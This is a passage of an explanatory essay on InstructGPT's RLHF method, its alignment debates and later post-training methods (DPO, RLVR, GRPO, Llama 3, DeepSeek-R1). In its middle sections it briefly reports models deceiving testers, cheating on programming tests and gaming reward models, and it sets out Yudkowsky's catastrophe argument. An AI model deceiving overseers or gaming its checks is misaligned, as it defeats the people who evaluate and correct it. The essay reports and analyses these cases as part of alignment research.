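Nineteen of the roughly 40 labelers answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The labelers' judgements also reflected the views of the researchers who instructed them. OpenAI's customers had influence too, since their prompts determined which tasks the model practiced. For much of the project, these customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees, so the group was skewed towards people connected to the company. A customer's interests can also differ from those of its users. For example, a company may want users to spend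 as long as possible on its platform, while the users may not want to.

The researchers do not argue that any of these groups is the right one to decide. They write that no system can be aligned to everyone's preferences at once, and suggest training models that different groups could adapt to their own values. They also think simply averaging preferences is sometimes wrong, and that a minority's views should count for more when a text mainly affects that minority. They did neither when training InstructGPT. The NeurIPS version moves the whole discussion to an appendix, but still states in its introduction whose preferences the model follows.

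"Alignment" in this paper is a narrower achievement than the word suggests. The researchers note that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data, but they distinguish their own work by its purpose, which was to develop ways of aligning general-purpose AI and not just to improve a product. The work serves that purpose only if its results are informative about more capable systems.

### Whether the results apply to more capable systems

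Ouyang and colleagues argue that working on existing models shows researchers what works and what doesn't, which speculation about future systems cannot do. They also point out that several proposals for aligning superhuman AI use RLHF as a component. OpenAI had already used it to train a model to summarize whole books, and people struggle to check such summaries. The researchers concede that their approach does not directly address problems that arise only in superhuman systems.

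The InstructGPT paper reports that the model could follow some instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, though labelers had given it very little training on either. This is evidence that a model can learn to follow instructions on tasks beyond those it was mainly trained on, which matters because people can't supervise a model on every task. But the researchers picked prompts that illustrated the effect and did not measure it. GPT-3 could already do such tasks with careful prompting, so the training extended instruction-following to tasks the model was already able to do. The examples don't show that a model would also learn good judgement about tasks its supervisors can't assess.

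Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a prominent critic of relying on human feedback. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), published three months after the InstructGPT paper, he argues that human raters make systematic errors, so a model that learns their ratings perfectly learns the errors too. He also argues that a very powerful system that maximized those ratings would kill the people giving them. The step from biased ratings to death is not obvious, and *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a discussion of this passage, begins with a reader who doesn't understand it. The reasoning seems to be that a stronger optimizer is better at finding cases where raters give a bad outcome a high rating. InstructGPT's hedging is a harmless example of a model learning its raters' bias.

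Yudkowsky also objects to learning by trial and error. He accepts that people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects them to have to succeed "on the first critical try", because a sufficiently powerful misaligned system would leave no one to correct the mistake. If he is right, the feedback that the InstructGPT researchers value would be unavailable when it was needed most.

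Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, answered arguments of this kind the following January in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). He agrees that simple versions of RLHF will run into trouble, and may fail entirely, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a model could behave well until it was too late to stop it. But he thinks it is hard to make progress on such problems before solving the basic ones. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a model that learns from expensive human judgements. He adds that most arguments for catastrophe apply only above human level, and it is unclear how far above. He considers it an open empirical question whether models will learn to deceive their trainers despite simple countermeasures. He also warns against treating all progress on RLHF as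 progress on alignment.

The main disagreement is therefore about timing. InstructGPT was a useful first step if RLHF and its successors keep working until AI can help people evaluate answers they couldn't judge alone. But if these methods fail suddenly in a system too powerful to correct, its success on customers' prompts in 2022 will have been little help.

Later models give some support to Christiano's side. In January 2026 Jan Leike, who had led the InstructGPT team with Ryan Lowe, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that it had not been obvious that alignment would survive a large increase in reinforcement learning. Among early models trained this way, OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in tests, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests. Leike nevertheless thought the problem looked increasingly solvable, though he cautioned in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*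 that solving it would still take work. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, similarly describes most current models as "pretty well aligned". According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

Researchers could see these failures and try again, as Christiano's argument requires. Yudkowsky's prediction is about a system where researchers wouldn't get a second attempt, so the good record of weaker models is only limited evidence against his prediction.

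## Mu Li's assessment and what happened to the method after 2022

According to a viewer's notes from February 2023, Li said in the lecture that InstructGPT is a practical technique. He said some labeled data can quickly make a fairly large language model good enough to use in a field one cares about, so the paper gives people who want to build products a workable approach. He also said that reinforcement learning makes the system more complex and less stable, and that "maybe" one could label more data and fine-tune on it.

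These notes are the only source for either remark. The Chinese one is probably close to Li's own words, because it has the loose phrasing of speech. Li lectures in Chinese, so the English one is at best a paraphrase, and the suggestion after "maybe" could be the viewer's.

Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT baseline, which seems to contradict the second remark, but the comparison wasn't a fair test because InstructGPT also learned from a large set of rankings that the SFT model didn't use. Ouyang and colleagues didn't try putting the same labor into writing more answers. Soon after the InstructGPT paper was published, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* called for research to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the preference data.

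Rankings could plausibly teach a model things that more written answers would not, because people can often recognize a better answer than they could write, and a ranking also shows the model what to avoid. It is unclear from the remark which kind of labels is meant, though, and fine-tuning directly on people's judgements was already possible. *InstructGPT/ChatGPT 简读* mentions Diamante, a 2022 chatbot project that used human feedback but replaced reinforcement learning with an extra term in the loss.

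### Direct preference optimization

In May 2023, five months after Li's lecture, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published a way to train on rankings without reinforcement learning, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The method, known as DPO, starts from the formula that Ziegler and colleagues had given for the best balance between reward and KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

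Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, usually the SFT model, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model, which InstructGPT's reward model also uses, depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $Z(x)$ term, so it cancels. That leaves a loss that depends only on the probabilities the two language models give to the answers:

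$$L(\theta)=-E\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the reward model's loss, except that an answer's score is now $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under the reference model. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and both answers in a pair are 50 tokens long. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so both scores are 0 and the predicted probability that a labeler prefers $y_w$ is 0.5. If training makes each token of $y_w$ 10% more probable and each token of $y_l$ 10% less probable, the difference between the scores becomes $0.1\times(4.77+5.27)\approx 1.0$. The predicted probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31.

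DPO needs no separate reward model because the language model's own probabilities supply the scores. It also needs no reinforcement-learning loop, because the answers are already in the dataset and the model generates no text during training. Developers can adjust the model much as they would in SFT, using two networks instead of PPO's four. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this makes the method much simpler to implement and more stable. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect the result, and DPO avoids this source of error.

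Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or outperformed PPO-based methods "with virtually no tuning of hyperparameters", the settings that developers choose before training. But Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF book, recalls in his essay *Tülu 3* that no clearly influential model used DPO until late 2023. Models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tulu 2 then succeeded with a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller. DPO was evidently more sensitive to its settings than the paper had suggested, although adjusting a learning rate is easier than fixing a training loop with four networks.

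Unlike PPO, basic DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so as the model changes, the comparisons may no longer cover the mistakes it makes. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalizes to unfamiliar prompts compared with an explicit reward model. They also asked whether a slight drop in performance in one of their experiments was a form of over-optimization, the problem that made the KL penalty necessary in InstructGPT.

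### Llama 3 and Li's own company

Meta chose DPO for Llama 3 in 2024, for much the same reason given in the remark attributed to Li. It wanted a simple, scalable procedure, and considered reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO less stable and harder to scale. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters, and at that size every additional network needs a lot of computing resources. Meta also tried PPO, and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

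For Llama 3, Meta used SFT, DPO and rejection sampling instead of PPO. In rejection sampling, the model typically writes 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, and a reward model picks the best one for the next round of SFT. Meta repeated the process for six rounds and collected new human preferences along the way, which partly solves the problem of outdated comparisons. Llama 3 is strong evidence that a company could build a leading assistant without PPO, but not that it could do so without human rankings or reward models.

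Alibaba made a similar choice for Qwen 2. According to Raschka, its developers fine-tuned the model on 500,000 examples for two epochs and then used DPO. They still added this preference stage even though they had about 40 times as many fine-tuning examples as InstructGPT had in SFT.

Li's company, Boson AI, released its own model in June 2024, according to Featherless' *Higgs-Llama-3-70B* (2024). The description in Boson AI's *Higgs-Llama-3-70B* illustrates both remarks. Boson specialized Meta's pretrained 70-billion-parameter model for role-playing. It first did SFT on its own instruction and chat data, then made preference pairs with the help of human labelers and its private language models, and finally ran several rounds of "preference optimization". The term usually means DPO or a similar method, though Boson doesn't name the algorithm.

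The model scored 49.6 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, and 63.2 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Meta's own instruction-trained version scored 41.1 and 56.2. These results support the claim that a company can quickly adapt a large model for its own purposes. OpenAI hadn't tested that claim in the InstructGPT paper, because it trained a general assistant. But the results are Boson's own, and neither test measures role-playing. A company also needs a strong pretrained model, which Meta had made much easier to get by releasing Llama's weights.

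Boson's practice may not reflect Li's personal opinion. According to an apparently machine-made summary posted by the blogger yfgit2012 (2024), Li said in a talk that data determines a model's upper limit and algorithms its lower limit, and he praised Anthropic's investment in data. This fits a preference for more data over a more complicated algorithm, but the summary doesn't mention RLHF. 凤凰网 reported that when Li joined Aimotion in November 2026, he said the next stage of AI would center on deployment in complex business settings. That resembles his interest in InstructGPT as a way to build products. Neither statement shows whether he changed his mind about reinforcement learning.

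### DeepSeek-R1 and checkable rewards

By August 2024, the case against reinforcement learning on human preferences looked strong. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" because it rewards answers that look good to people, whether or not they solve the problem. He wrote that developers can't train a language model with it for long, because the model learns to get high scores with bad answers. Real reinforcement learning, in his view, would need a reward like winning a game, and it is hard to define one for summarizing an article.

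Mathematics and programming do have such rewards, because a program can compare a final answer with the known solution or run code against tests. Tülu 3, an open model from November 2024, was trained with these rewards after SFT and DPO, and its developers called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took this training further.

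DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model using reinforcement learning, with no SFT. The model wrote out its reasoning and a final answer, and received rewards for correct answers and for using the required format. On AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, its accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. This approach was the opposite of the one suggested in the notes, which was to replace reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning.

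DeepSeek also simplified the algorithm by doing without PPO's value function. Course slides from San Diego State University, or SDSU, point out that for a 70-billion-parameter model this function can mean holding a third network of that size in memory, beside the model in training and the reference model. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline:

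$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage $A_i$ determines how strongly training makes answer $i$ more or less probable. If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so developers need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

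Checkable answers change the argument about labeling more data. SFT requires someone to write the whole solution, which is expensive for hard problems. RLVR needs only the final answer or a set of tests, and the model can find lines of reasoning that nobody wrote down. Unlike a reward model's scores, RLVR's reward also stays accurate as the model changes during training. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in R1-Zero's training partly for this reason. Checks can also be wrong, since a program may pass weak tests without solving the problem.

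R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1, the model it meant people to use, in more stages. It fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of worked examples, applied reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks, and then fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that the model had produced and DeepSeek had filtered. A final round of reinforcement learning used automatic checks for reasoning tasks. For general requests, which a program couldn't check, it used reward models trained on preferences, as InstructGPT had.

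DeepSeek's smaller models give the second remark some support. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that the company fine-tuned on R1's 800,000 examples scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size that it trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. Fine-tuning on more data worked better here, but only because reinforcement learning had already produced a stronger model to write the data. In *Back to the future*, Tatsunori Hashimoto likewise argues that simple algorithms can achieve a lot in instruction tuning with the right data.

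### Post-training in 2025 and 2026

Developers now call everything after pretraining "post-training", and it covers much more than it did in 2022. According to PyTorch's *A Primer on LLM Post-Training* (2025), models gain the ability to think before acting, plan, use tools and check their own code in this phase. In Interconnects' *The state of post training 2025* (2025), Lambert divides it into instruction fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement fine-tuning for specific tasks. He says the "DPO vs. PPO" debate belonged to the previous year and the field had moved on to improving its best practices.

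University courses from 2026 teach the methods side by side. In *Lecture 7* of Stanford's course on language processing, Diyi Yang (2026) planned 20 minutes on RLHF, 25 on DPO and 5 on InstructGPT and ChatGPT. That March, Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) covered RLHF, RLVR and current recipes. At the National University of Singapore, Wei (2026) presented post-training as fine-tuning plus reinforcement learning, with reasoning "toward a verified, correct outcome" as one of its aims. These course plans show that DPO joined RLHF in the standard curriculum without replacing it, though they are only a rough guide to what companies do.

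Chinese companies have moved in the same direction. The founder of Zhipu, the head of Moonshot AI and leading researchers from Alibaba and Tencent spoke at a Beijing summit on 10 January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Wallstreetcn's report on the event, *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), describes an industry shift from chat to agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and towards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In September 2026, the developers of MiMo-V2.6 used a single reinforcement-learning system for code, vision and safety, with redesigned rewards. But data still matters a great deal when reinforcement learning is central. The headline of 雷峰网's *深度拆解 MiMo-V2.6* calls 25,000 trajectories, or records of a model working through a task, the model's real trump card.

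The complaint about engineering remains valid. Wu (2025), in *Effectively Scaling Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, traces a progression from RLHF to reasoning to agents and presents new software for the scaling problems at each stage. One problem is that some answers take far longer to finish than others, so much of the hardware sits idle if every machine waits for the slowest answer before the next update. In asynchronous training, some machines keep generating answers while others update the model, so some answers come from slightly outdated parameters. Li accepted the same trade-off in his 2014 parameter server. Agents make the problem worse because they work over many turns, and Alibaba's Jingren Zhou names them as a source of new demand for asynchronous systems. Companies have accepted the added complexity because they value what reinforcement learning can do.

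### Which parts of RLHF are still needed

The suggestion to label more data and fine-tune on it combines separate questions about preference data, reward models and reinforcement learning. Developers have dropped each of the three in at least one successful model:

| Model | Preference data | Reward model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zephyr-Beta (2023) | Yes, from an AI judge | No | No |
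| Llama 3 (2024) | Yes | Yes, to select answers | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Yes, for general requests | Yes, for general requests | Yes |

Preference data is unnecessary where a program can check the answer. It remains useful for tone, helpfulness and open-ended writing, which made up much of what OpenAI's customers asked for in 2022. An AI judge can supply the preferences instead of people, as one did for Zephyr-Beta. But AI judges have biases too, and their standards ultimately come from human writing and choices.

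The case for a separate reward model is weaker than it was in 2022. Direct preference optimization (DPO) can learn from the same human comparisons without one, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces it with a check that the answer is correct. Meta and DeepSeek still found reward models useful for judging new answers, which a fixed set of comparisons can't do.

Whether developers need reinforcement learning depends on their goal. Llama 3 and Qwen 2 show that they didn't need it to make a good general assistant by the standards of 2024, so the remark attributed to Li was sound for the kind of model he was discussing. For reasoning and long tasks, the evidence since R1 favors reinforcement learning, at least for developers trying to advance the state of the art. Developers who can train a model on a stronger model's answers may still do better with fine-tuning alone.
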